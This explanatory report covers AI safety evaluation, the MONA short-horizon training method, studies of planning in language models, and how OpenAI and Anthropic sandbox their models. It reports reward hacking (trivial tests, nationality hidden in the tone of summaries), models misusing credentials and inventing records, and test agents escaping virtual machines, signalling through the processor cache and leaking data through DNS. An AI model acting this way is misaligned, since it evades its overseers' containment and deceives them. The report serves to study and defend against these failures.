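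OpenAI tested the method's predictions by registering forecasts of how often GPT-5.4 Thinking would show each of 20 undesirable behaviours, then comparing them with the rates in real use. In related work, it measured such behaviours on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, and compared the rates with those in its own products. For 95 per cent of the predictions, the real rate was within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude). A forecast of one failure in 10,000 would then mean a real rate between about one in 110,000 and one in 900. Such forecasts can distinguish common problems from rare ones, but the range is far too wide to certify a strict limit. Old conversations also give little information about uses that nobody has tried.

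### From provoked failures to everyday rates

A model's rate of failure in ordinary use is how often the circumstances that lead to the failure arise, multiplied by how often the model fails in them. A laboratory experiment estimates only the second number, and only for circumstances that the researchers chose. The 95.2 per cent rate of misaligned actions in o3's log task came from an unreleased version of the model, under instructions that pushed it strongly towards a goal. The experiment didn't measure how often equally strong pressure arises in real conversations. At the same failure rate, there would be about 950 failures in a million conversations if such pressure arose in one in 1,000, and about one if it arose in one in a million.

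Schoen and Nitishinskaya looked for metagaming in real use. They confirmed it in about 0.01 per cent of a sample of internal Codex conversations and about 0.03 per cent of replies in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. These figures are far below the rates in the alignment tests, but they come from different models, so they can't be used to convert test rates into rates in real use.

Adversarial audits deliberately widen this difference. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests and monitoring with audits in which other agents search for failures. According to Infobae, the auditors found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked them and invented records without telling the user. RBC-Ukraine's report on the same OpenAI publication (2026) notes that such findings depend on the auditors' access and resources and don't show how often the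 problems occur in practice.

Audits can also miss serious problems. After cybersecurity incidents in 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its checks before release hadn't revealed misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for the behaviours involved, including a hacking exercise that can't be solved by attacking only the permitted targets. Such a test can detect a known failure if it returns, but Anthropic could write it only after the failure had happened.

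## Experiments on training with short horizons

Tests can reveal that a finished model has learned to cheat. Another approach is to change the training so that some kinds of cheating are never rewarded. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) describe one such method from Google DeepMind in *MONA*, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The method trains a model on each step of a task using only that step's reward, which can include an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later.

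### Reward hacking in one step or several

Some reward hacking takes a single step, as when a chatbot flatters its user and the person rating the reply gives it a high score. *Multi-step reward hacking* is an undesired strategy that earns a high total reward and requires at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. A coding agent might write tests that almost any program would pass, then write a bad program that passes them. Each test may be correct, but passing them all doesn't show that the program works.

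A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response it could react to, so a whole chat reply can be one step. Farquhar and colleagues argue that hacks spread over several steps can be much harder to detect, because there are more possible sequences to check and an early step can weaken the checks on later ones. Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing it and correcting the reward. MONA is meant to work even when nobody notices the hacking.

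### The two objectives

At step *i*, an agent in state *s*ᵢ takes action *a*ᵢ. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains it to maximise

*r*(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ) + E[*γr*(*s*ᵢ₊₁, *a*ᵢ₊₁) + *γ*²*r*(*s*ᵢ₊₂, *a*ᵢ₊₂) + …]

where *γ* is the discount factor and the sum runs to the end of the episode. MONA replaces everything after the first term with the overseer's approval:

*r*(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ) + approval(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ)

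To train a network with a short horizon, the researchers let the agent complete the whole task. They then cut the record into one-step episodes and apply a standard training algorithm.

In an invented example, a coding agent first writes tests, which an overseer scores, and then writes a program, which earns a score for passing those tests.

| First step | Score for the tests | Score for the program | Total |
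|---|---|---|---|
| Honest tests | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Trivial tests | 0.85 | 1.0 | 1.85 |

Ordinary training favors the trivial tests because they lead to a total reward of 1.85, compared with 1.5 for the honest tests. Discounting reverses this only if *γ* is below 1/8. MONA favors the honest tests because it counts only the reward for the test-writing step, which is 0.9 for honest tests and 0.85 for trivial ones. It then trains the agent to write the best program it can for whichever tests it has.

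Now suppose the overseer waits for the program's score and adds it to the approval for the tests. The first step then earns 1.5 with honest tests and 1.85 with trivial ones, so training again favours the trivial tests, even though the objective still covers only one step. MONA therefore requires approval that doesn't depend on what happens after the action. MONA also depends on the overseer's judgement. An overseer who gave the trivial tests 0.95 would reward a single-step hack, which MONA can't prevent.

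### The incentive theorem

Farquhar and colleagues use the same kind of causal influence diagram as the proof for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. They prove that a MONA agent choosing an action has a control incentive over the immediate state, reward and approval, but not over any later state or reward, because later rewards don't count towards its objective. An ordinary agent has a control incentive over all of them.

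The agent still has a reason to impress the overseer, for example by making a bad action look promising. The theorem describes incentives, and Farquhar and colleagues say that it doesn't guarantee behaviour. Even a perfect one-step optimiser may take the first step of a hack because that step happens to earn a high immediate reward, and then be able to exploit it. They also give a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead collects a total reward of 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead collects −91, so a shorter horizon doesn't always mean less total reward. They consider a hack found by accident far less dangerous than one the agent was trained to find. This is plausible, since few long schemes pay off at every stage, but they don't prove it.

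### Writing tests

The first experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on simple Python problems. The agent wrote ten tests, and a second, fixed copy of the model scored them for validity and correctness, but not for whether they covered enough cases. The agent then wrote a program, which was scored on the share of those tests it passed, with a small penalty for length. The test score counted a tenth as much as the program score. The researchers trained ten agents with each method, using different random seeds.

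After about 500 training steps, ordinary training had produced blatant cheating. Asked to write a program that sorts a list, one agent wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order. Its program returned whatever list it received. The ordinary agents scored highly on their own tests but badly on a separate set of good tests they never saw. The MONA agents received a lower measured reward but did better on the separate tests. On the sorting problem, the MONA agent called Python's sorting function. Agents of both kinds had tried cheating strategies during training, but only ordinary training reinforced them.

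To get this result, the researchers had to weaken Gemini 1.5 Flash, which could already solve such problems. They told it to act as a bad programmer so that training could improve it, and they acknowledge that this probably affects what the model explores. The agent could also still hack the tests in a single step, by writing a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer.

### Loan decisions

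In the second experiment, the same model read an invented loan application and wrote a summary that was supposed to leave out the applicant's nationality. It then accepted or rejected the application after reading only the summary. A fixed model penalised any mention of nationality.

The researchers built the data so that using nationality would increase the agent's reward. The correct decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, while the applicant's finances indicated the correct decision only 70 per cent of the time. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one. An agent that ignored nationality could therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while an agent that used it could reach 1.

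Across five seeds, agents with ordinary training scored above 0.4 with almost no penalties. They had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. For example, they described a Welsh applicant's loan as "relatively small", but stressed how little income an otherwise identical English applicant had left. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agents' scores fell sharply. The MONA agents scored about 0.4, and the change had little effect on their scores.

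The experiment is good evidence that ordinary training can teach a model to pass hidden information to a later step, but it doesn't show that monitoring causes the hiding. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty for mentioning nationality, so that it rewarded mentions, and the agent still conveyed nationality through tone. This suggests that the penalty didn't teach the ordinary agents to hide what they were doing. The researchers think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality.

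The researchers also tested approval based on outcomes. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, let the copy make the decision, and used the score for that decision as the approval. The agent still had a one-step horizon, but it again learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries. Freezing the copy stops the agent from coordinating with its later self, but the agent can still learn how the copy reacts.

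### Blocking a camera

The third experiment used a grid of 16 squares with two boxes and a hole. The agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 for each move. The episode ended when a camera detected a box entering the hole, so the agent was meant to push in only one. If the agent first blocked the camera's view with a box, it could push both boxes into the hole and collect the reward twice.

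This environment is small enough to calculate the best plan for any horizon, so the researchers could vary the horizon directly. With a horizon of one step and accurate approval, the agent pushed in one box as intended. As the horizon grew, it blocked the camera more often. Adding random errors to the approval made the one-step agent less reliable at the task, but even with large errors, there was a somewhat longer horizon at which the agent performed well without cheating.

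They also trained a small neural network on the task, with ten trials for each method, and got the same contrast. In a further test, they started with a network that always blocked the camera, and training it with MONA made it stop. MONA can therefore remove an established habit in this environment, as well as keep an agent from acquiring one.

The accurate approval in these tests came from a policy that the researchers had optimised for a second, correct reward. A developer with such a reward could train on it directly and wouldn't need MONA. The two language-model experiments are more realistic in this respect, because their overseers judged only part of what mattered.

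A fourth experiment was inconclusive. Pairs of agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to collude. The agents tried several ways of exchanging information, including hiding it in their opening bids, but never settled on one, so the experiment could not show whether MONA prevents collusion.

### Learned approval

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the accurate approval in the camera task with approval learned from examples. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely an action was to belong to intended behaviour and to reward hacking. The difference between these probabilities served as the approval.

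| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data the original researchers released. Heath checked those data and reran the version that calculates plans exactly, but didn't retrain the networks at full scale. Heath therefore confirmed what the original experiment recorded but didn't repeat the experiment.

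The third row comes from a small pilot by one independent researcher. Its best run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. In about 88 per cent of episodes the agent neither did the task properly nor cheated. Heath points out that if an agent fails at everything, it has no opportunity to cheat, so the zero may only mean the agent had learned very little. Longer training could bring back the intended behaviour, the hacking or both.

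### How much foresight to give the overseer

Learned approval is one of many ways to supply foresight, and Farquhar and colleagues rank several others by safety. In the safest, the overseer imagines finishing the task personally and approves an action if it would help. This rules out any plan the overseer couldn't carry out. In another, the overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without seeing what it does next. Farquhar and colleagues expect this less restrictive method to be the right choice in many cases.

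The overseer could also consult better forecasters, such as a prediction market, but accurate forecasts of reward could lead it to approve a hack. In the loan experiment, traders might notice the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the hack without knowing it was there. At the far end of the ranking, the overseer watches the whole episode and calculates the reward that followed, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

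*MONA* proves two further theorems about how this choice affects the trained agent. If approval equals the future reward that an expert could expect to earn after the action, the agent does at least as well as the expert. If approval equals the future reward under the best possible policy, the agent learns a best possible policy. But that policy is best only according to the reward, so if the reward contains a loophole, approval based on perfect foresight of the reward teaches the agent to exploit it. The overseer's approval has to reflect what people want, and more accurate forecasts of reward don't ensure that it does.

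### Planning in models that predict the next word

A model trained on a myopic objective might still look ahead. Language models are a natural test case because pre-training scores each prediction only on the next token.

Next-token prediction is less short-sighted than it sounds. To predict the tenth token, a transformer uses internal results from the first nine positions, so training also adjusts the computation at those positions to improve the later prediction. Training doesn't reward the model for steering the text towards easier words, because the training text is fixed. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, blocked the training signal from each prediction to earlier positions, which they called myopic training, and measured how much worse the resulting models were.

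The first experiment used an artificial task in which preparing ahead is very useful. At some positions, a small transformer had to add up the sines of ten earlier numbers. An ordinary model learned to calculate each sine before it was needed. In one version of the task, its error was 0.003, while the myopic model's was 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero.

On ordinary English text the difference was small. A version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, where lower is better. A model that couldn't use earlier positions at all scored 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94 per cent of the benefit of context. Apparently, most of the information that helped later predictions had already been computed for the current one. In a second set of models, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters,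 the gap grew with size, although these had all begun with ordinary training.

Rhyming verse gives more direct evidence of planning. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit", and its internal representation of that word was active before it began the line. Altering the representation changed both the last word and the words leading up to it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) contrasts planning with improvisation, in which a model writes a line word by word and looks for a rhyme only at the end.

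Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count a model as planning only if its internal representation of a later word causes it both to write that word and to choose earlier words that fit it. They asked models in the Qwen-3 family to continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". A model planning to write "accountant" should first write "an". The two smallest models always wrote "a", while the model with 14 billion parameters usually wrote "an" where it was correct. Switching off its features for the planned word made "an" less likely. On couplets, the larger models found a rhyme more than half the time but seldom chose the rest of the line to fit it.

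Finding information about a later word inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) read the coming rhyme from the internal state at the line break in large models from three families, then replaced that state with one from a verse with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line switched to the new rhyme in up to 63 per cent of samples. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the replacement had almost no effect because those models kept using the last word of the first line. The 63 per cent figure is based on only five pairs of prompts and has an uncertainty range of 48 to 78 per cent.

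*What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The apparent conflict need not be real, since a model can prepare a rhyme without relying on what it has stored at the line break.

The rhyme experiments show that a model can plan a few words beyond the token it is about to write, but not that it will sacrifice reward now to gain more in a later episode. MONA would allow a model to plan a rhyme, since a whole couplet could fall within one step. Several of the models had received further training after learning to predict text, so next-token prediction may not be the only source of the planning.

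### What myopic training leaves in place

Farquhar and colleagues accept that a policy trained myopically can still work over long periods, just as models trained on single tokens write coherent paragraphs. They describe Richard Ngo's 2020 doubts about the value of myopic training as a concern that a model could learn to optimise for something within its context, even though no training step was meant to reward long-term optimisation. They also concede that if developers succeed in giving a model a lasting "character", it may pursue hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged.

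MONA only partly answers this, because it removes one source of long-term scheming, the training reward, but not the others. In the invented example, the overseer scores honest tests 0.05 higher than trivial ones. If it gave both 0.9, training would favor neither, and a model that already preferred trivial tests would keep that preference. Farquhar and colleagues expect hidden strategies to lower the reward somewhat at each step, in which case training could remove them. The network that stopped blocking the camera supports this view, but it was small, operated on a grid of 16 squares, and lacked the habits that a language model brings from pre-training.

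Choosing among trained models can also bring back a long horizon. Suppose a developer trains twenty coding agents with MONA and releases the one with the highest total score. If one agent happens to write trivial tests, it scores 1.85 while the agents that write real tests score 1.5, so the developer releases the one with trivial tests. Each agent's training was myopic, but the selection rewarded the result of the whole task. The same thing can happen when a developer tries different training settings over many runs and keeps those with the highest total. Scoring with checks that the agent can't influence, like the separate tests in the first experiment, would avoid this.

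### The cost in capability

An agent trained with MONA will almost always earn less measured reward than one trained to maximise total reward. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who shared their first impression would have disapproved of it, so an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned to play it.

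When the reward is only a proxy, a surprising strategy with a high score may be brilliant or may exploit a flaw in the proxy, and people can't always tell which. MONA gives up both kinds. In Go this would only lose good strategies, because the rules define winning exactly and any surprising strategy that wins is a good one. With a proxy reward, the trade is worth making when the harm from an undetected hack could be large compared with the value of an unexpected success.

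The developer also has to decide how much work counts as one step. Each step must be small enough that the overseer can judge it accurately and the agent can't do unacceptable harm within it. A single edit by the coding agent is easier to judge than a week's work, but judging every edit takes more effort. Farquhar and colleagues describe a compromise that counts the rewards of the next few steps and adds approval for the position the agent reaches after them. In a version of the camera task where the agent needed several boxes to block the view, longer horizons remained safe. A developer facing an unknown hack wouldn't know how many steps it takes, so they would have to assume it takes few.

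### Advice and actual use

Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems. They advise developers to improve monitoring first, because they think people can still detect and correct reward hacking before it does catastrophic harm. They make an exception for developers who train against a monitor and can't tolerate even rare disguised failures. Their example is an agent that learns to make money by sending malicious software, which a scanner detects. Ordinary training that penalises detection might teach the agent to compress the software so that the scanner misses it.

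This advice dates from 2025 and assumes weak agents and low stakes. Both assumptions are harder to defend after the failures that led OpenAI to pause internal access to a long-running model. It is unclear whether MONA would have prevented those failures, since some may have involved only a single step or had nothing to do with reward.

The evidence for MONA so far comes from research experiments, and neither *MONA* nor Heath's extension describes a deployed product trained with it. Farquhar and colleagues observe that developers increasingly train language models over many steps, the opposite of MONA's approach. OpenAI also describes models of its own that keep working on a task for a long time.

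However, how long an agent works doesn't reveal the horizon of its training objective. A developer could score each step of a week-long project separately or reward only the finished result. A company that scores each chat reply by itself is already using a short horizon, perhaps only because that is convenient. If it later trains the same model on whether entire projects succeed, the horizon becomes as long as the project.

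## How developers sandbox their systems and limit what they control

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI set out how it manages the risks of its most capable models from training to public release. Its account describes four layers of protection:

- *Alignment* training makes a model more likely to behave as its developers intend.
- *Security and sandboxing* limit the files, tools and networks the model can reach.
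- *Blocking safeguards* assess users' requests and the model's actions, and stop dangerous ones.
- *Monitoring and response* detect unusual behaviour so that people or software can intervene.

The four layers do not include a short training horizon. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the account, explains that if one layer fails, OpenAI wants another to prevent the harm, limit it or alert somebody who can act.

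Layers of security help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose three barriers each fail in one attempt out of 100. If the failures are independent, about one attempt in a million gets past all three. But if a single fault, such as a stolen administrator's password, opens all three in one attempt out of 1,000, agents get through about a thousand times as often. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes network controls designed to avoid such shared failures, so that an agent that takes over one program or supporting service does not also gain access to the internet or to other internal networks.

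### From research to public release

OpenAI relies on different layers as a model moves towards release, and the model has to pass a safety review before each move. This table follows the summary by 日本時事新聞:

| Stage | Where people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated environments | Sandboxing, monitoring |
| Internal use | Staff's everyday work, outside the sandbox | Alignment, classifiers, monitoring |
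| Public release | Individuals and organisations everywhere | Alignment, classifiers, investigation afterwards |

The classifiers are programs that judge whether a request or action is dangerous.

OpenAI gives several reasons for limiting its models most tightly during research. The models haven't finished the safety training and reviews required for release. Researchers run them on an unusual scale, in one case using 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. Training also involves huge numbers of actions that nobody reviews individually. If each of those 10,000 agents made one request a minute, and each request took a person ten seconds to check, checking them all would take nearly 1,700 people working without a break.

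When OpenAI uses a model internally, the model can access the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. OpenAI considers this a major change in risk. Before internal use begins, the company tests the model for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions, and replays records of past work in Codex to see how the model tends to behave.

Sandboxing gives the most protection when a model interacts little with the outside world. A model that answers colleagues' messages and changes a company's code needs access to both, so the company has to loosen the sandbox and rely more on the model's alignment, for which it has no proof.

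Once a model is public, some users deliberately try to make it cause harm. OpenAI then also investigates by comparing activity across several accounts, and it restricts some of its models' strongest abilities in cybersecurity and biology to specialists it has vetted.

### Restricted processes and containers

A program can open a file or a network connection only through a system call, which is a request to the operating system's kernel. If the operating system filters a program's system calls, the program is called a *restricted process*. The strictest mode of seccomp, a Linux filter, permits only four calls: reading, writing, exiting and returning from an interruption. A coding agent couldn't work in that mode, because it has to open files and start other programs.

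Developers therefore use looser rules for agents. Anthropic's Claude Code can run commands in a sandbox that limits access to files and the network. Operating system features enforce these limits on each command and every program it starts, so an agent can't avoid them by writing a script and running that instead. Network traffic passes through a proxy, a separate program that runs outside the sandbox and checks each destination.

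Limits on files and networks depend on each other. An agent with an open network connection can send out any file it can read. An agent that can write anywhere on the computer might change the settings of another program that has network access, then use that program to escape the sandbox.

A *container* gives a group of programs their own view of the computer, with its own files, list of running programs and network connection. It can also limit their use of memory and processor time. But all the containers on a computer share one kernel, so an agent that finds a flaw in the kernel may be able to control everything else on the machine. Google's gVisor reduces this risk by handling system calls in a separate program, so that untrusted code doesn't deal directly with the shared kernel. Users then have to trust gVisor's code, which may also have flaws.

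A sandbox restricts only the parts of an agent that run inside it. Anthropic warns in its documentation that Claude Code's command sandbox covers only commands. The tool's built-in functions for editing files and any connections to outside tools that the user has added still run directly on the user's computer. Running all of Claude Code inside a container or a virtual machine restricts these as well.

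None of these arrangements changes what Claude Code sends to the model. The user's prompts and the files that Claude reads go to Anthropic's servers, because the model runs there. The company that forbids its coding agent to send data outside the project therefore has to either include the model's provider in its list of approved destinations or use a model that runs on its own machines.

A sandbox also has to be switched on. According to Claude Almanac, an unofficial guide, Claude Code treats an unavailable sandbox as a hard failure only if a certain setting is on. The setting suits organisations that require a sandbox for security. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a stricter system for stopping research models. If that system breaks down, the models' output stops too.

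### Virtual machines

A *virtual machine* imitates a complete computer, including its own operating system and kernel. The agent inside it can damage or take over that kernel without gaining control of the real computer. A program called a hypervisor isolates the virtual machine from the real computer, so the hypervisor must be free of exploitable flaws. Each virtual machine runs a whole operating system, so it uses extra memory and starts more slowly.

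This is smaller and simpler to trust than a shared kernel, but agents have found flaws in it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, agents that OpenAI had told to test its defences escaped from virtual machines, and OpenAI reported and fixed the flaws.

Virtual machines on the same computer also share a processor, which keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. One program can signal another by changing what is in the cache. The second program measures how long its own data takes to load, and can read a fast load as 1 and a slow load as 0. OpenAI's test agents used the cache this way to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. Rules on file and network access don't cover this channel, because neither program opens a file or a connection. OpenAI responded partly by adding checks for models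 trying to collaborate.

The software that handles a model's output is another weak point. If a program outside the sandbox opens an agent's answer to score it, a carefully constructed answer could exploit a bug in that program. OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for such software and for code that a model has written.

### Network perimeters

OpenAI also surrounds the virtual machines with a *network perimeter*, made up of firewalls and cloud settings that control which connections can enter or leave a cluster of computers. If an agent breaks out of its virtual machine, the computer it reaches still has no direct route to the internet. The perimeter doesn't depend on the kernel or the hypervisor, so a single flaw in either shouldn't defeat it.

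A cluster would be very hard to run with no outside connections. Engineers need to monitor the machines and read their logs, and the machines need to check who is logging in. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI kept some connections for these purposes after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Its test agents later gained limited kinds of internet access through vulnerabilities they found in almost every one of these services. OpenAI has since patched the software and tightened the restrictions.

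An agent can send data out of a sandbox through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses. This is easy to overlook because looking up a name doesn't seem like sending data. An agent that looks up "bluefish77.example.com" passes the word "bluefish77", which could be a password, to whoever runs example.com. In September 2026 an OpenAI agent used a badly configured DNS service to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI then added blocks in two independent layers.

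### Training on a stored copy of the web

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, describes training its most capable models without access to the live internet. The models still need to learn to search and browse, so the company built what it calls an offline world, a large collection of copied and indexed web pages. When an agent searches, it gets results from this index, and when it opens a page, it receives the stored copy.

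According to Engadget, the agents still have browsers, coding environments and tools for operating a computer, and only authorised agents can communicate with one another. OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and most evaluations. If an agent tries to break into a website in the offline world, the real site never receives the request.

The collection is a service that agents use constantly, so a flaw in it could give them a way out of the sandbox. OpenAI's guidelines for reinforcement learning, summarised in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, recommend attacking every service a model could access during training, including the internet cache, to find such flaws. The guidelines don't cover internal use or public release.

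An offline copy also makes training less like real use. Stored pages don't change, and pages that nobody copied are missing. A copied booking site can't accept bookings unless someone builds a working imitation. An agent may learn habits that work on the copies but not on the live web, much as the CoinRun agent learned to run to the right because the coin was always there. It may also learn to recognise the copies as artificial. OpenAI's decision still seems reasonable, because it can test for a gap between training and use before release but can't undo an attack on somebody else's computer. However, the gap affects the alignment that OpenAI later depends on.

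Building the offline world was also a large engineering job. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), a Greek news report, describes earlier objections from people at AI companies to disconnecting models. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer explained in September that training needs many resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments. Nearly everything the engineer posted drew five to ten comments asking why the company didn't just unplug the models. Lowyat.NET's *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* notes that the engineer still considered sandboxing a solvable problem.

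Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, objected to air-gapping data centres, which means physically separating them from the internet. He argued that research teams would have to move into the data centres, in Iowa or elsewhere. He also doubted that the benefits would justify the burden for a company that did this alone. His objection doesn't fully apply to what OpenAI did, because the company removed the models' access to the live internet but kept some outside connections for running the cluster. This is less disruptive than an air gap, but it leaves connections that an air gap would remove.

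OpenAI intends to keep training offline until better safeguards justify wider access, though it hasn't said what those safeguards would have to achieve. Anthropic began limiting its newest models' access to the open internet about two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, according to InfoCom. Anthropic also places fixed limits on the files, network and execution environment of agents in its products. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that the company doesn't want safety to depend only on permission prompts or on the model's own training.

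### Permissions and credentials

The main principle of restricted control is *least privilege*, giving a program only the access it needs for its current task. Organisations tend to depart from this over time because people grant access for one job and forget to remove it. OpenAI reports reducing standing privileges, which are permissions an account holds all the time, in its research environment.

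**Credentials** are the passwords, keys and digital tokens that prove a program has permission to do something. Making them expire quickly, for example after an hour rather than a year, limits how long a thief can use them. An agent can still misuse a credential while it is valid, so it is even safer if the agent never holds it. The web version of Claude Code works this way with Git, the system that programmers use to store and share versions of their code. A proxy outside the sandbox holds the real credentials, so the agent can't leak them. The proxy also checks which branch, or separate version of the project, the agent wants to change before passing on the request.

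**Read-only access** prevents an agent from changing or deleting data but doesn't keep the data secret. Anthropic warns that any setup with outgoing network access can leak data that the agent can read. Developers may therefore need to block all access to a database of customers' addresses, rather than make it read-only.

**Allowlists** name what is permitted and block everything else. Claude Almanac lists three levels of network access for Claude Code's cloud environment: none, full, and a default that allows only approved sites. The default list includes GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket, where programmers store code. These sites suit a coding agent, but they carry the same risk as a public file-sharing site, so the company also needs to control which account the agent can use. InfoQ reports that Anthropic revised some of its designs after failures that involved permitted routes out of the sandbox.

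**Human approval** covers actions that are too consequential to allow automatically but too useful to forbid. Claude Code starts with read-only access and needs the user's approval to change files or run most commands. It can run a few harmless commands, such as displaying a file, without approval.

### One task from start to finish

Suppose the company asks its coding agent to fix a bug in the login page, and the fix needs a newer version of a library. A careful setup could limit each step as follows:

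| Step | Limit | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the project | New virtual machine with a copy of the project and no payment password | Someone may have left another password in the files |
| Reads about the library | Proxy allows only approved sites | A page may contain planted instructions |
| Downloads the library | Only from the company's own package store | The library may be malicious |
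| Edits the login code | Can write only in the project; release settings are read-only | The new code may have a security flaw |
| Runs the tests | No network, and a limit of ten minutes | The agent may have weakened a test |
| Submits the change | One-hour token for a single branch | The change may include private data |
| Releases the new version | A person must approve | The person may miss a flaw |

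A useful service such as a package store can weaken a sandbox. Many agents download from the store, so it connects machines that are otherwise separate, and it needs internet access to collect new packages. OpenAI's agents used a service of this kind to exchange messages and reach the internet before the Hugging Face break-in. A developer can reduce the risk by making the store read-only for agents and having a separate program fetch new packages.

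As with a verified action boundary, the limits on the agent's actions don't detect flaws in the code it is allowed to write. Flawed login code can do little harm inside the virtual machine, but after release it runs on the company's real servers, with access to customers' accounts. The sandbox gives the company time to find the flaw and a definite point, before release, to check for it.

### Approval prompts and fatigue

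Frequent permission prompts make approval less reliable and slow the work down. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) presented sandboxing as a way to reduce the number of prompts. InfoQ (2025) reported that the company was concerned about approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly click "approve" pay less attention to what they are approving.

With a sandbox, the user decides once which directories and network addresses the agent can use. Commands that stay within those limits run without a permission prompt, and the agent asks only when it needs something outside them. Anthropic found that sandboxing reduced these prompts by 84 per cent in its internal use.

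Suppose that without a sandbox the coding agent would make 1,000 requests for approval, one of them harmful. At 15 seconds each, reviewing them would take more than four hours. If the sandbox cuts the requests by 84 per cent, 160 remain, and reviewing them takes 40 minutes. If the harmful request is among them, the reviewer has to find one in 160 instead of one in 1,000. But if the sandbox allows the harmful command, it runs without anyone seeing it. The reduction is therefore an improvement only if the sandbox's limits make unseen commands safe enough.

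Anthropic describes the reduction as safe, which is plausible for commands that are confined to a project folder. But the 84 per cent figure counts prompts. It doesn't measure how many harmful commands people caught before or after the change, and it comes from the company that makes the product.

Software can also reduce prompts by deciding which actions a person should see. By default, OpenAI requires its staff to use a feature called Auto-Review when they work with Codex, according to 日本時事新聞. It assesses actions that might be dangerous and refers them back to the user. Harmful actions that such a filter misses go ahead without review, so it has to improve people's attention enough to make up for them. If a tired person reviewing everything catches half of all harmful actions, and the filter refers 90 per cent of them, the person has to catch more than about 56 per cent of those for the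 filter to be an improvement.

OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for models that work for long periods. A monitor follows the whole session and can pause it if the model seems to be bypassing a restriction. The user then reviews what happened and can resume the work if the alarm was false. If real problems are rare, this can cause fatigue again. Suppose one session in 10,000 is harmful, and the monitor flags every harmful session but also 1 per cent of harmless ones. Users would see about 100 false alarms for each real one, and many would probably get used to pressing "continue".

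### What the limits cost

Containment has slowed OpenAI's research. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its most capable models in research clusters from working on anything that could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. In mid-August many training and evaluation jobs for its forthcoming model, Astra, were still waiting to move to more secure environments, and safety and alignment work had priority. OpenAI describes the cost as great but doesn't give a total. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also reserved substantial computing power for agents that continuously attack its defences, and OpenAI uses the results in its safety cases.

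Restricting an agent stops it from doing some of its users' work. If the company disconnects its coding agent from every network, a programmer has to download the new library for it. Allowing access to one package store solves that problem but creates a route out of the sandbox. Stricter approval rules protect the release but delay urgent fixes when nobody is available to approve them. If the limits block too many ordinary tasks, people have a reason to choose full network access or switch the sandbox off, which leaves the company less protected than a looser rule would have.

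Tighter limits don't always make an agent less useful. Anthropic argues that fixed boundaries can both improve security and let an agent work more freely, because an agent that can't reach anything important doesn't have to ask permission before every command. This works for tasks that fit inside a project folder, but much less well for managing someone's email, because almost every useful action there affects another person.

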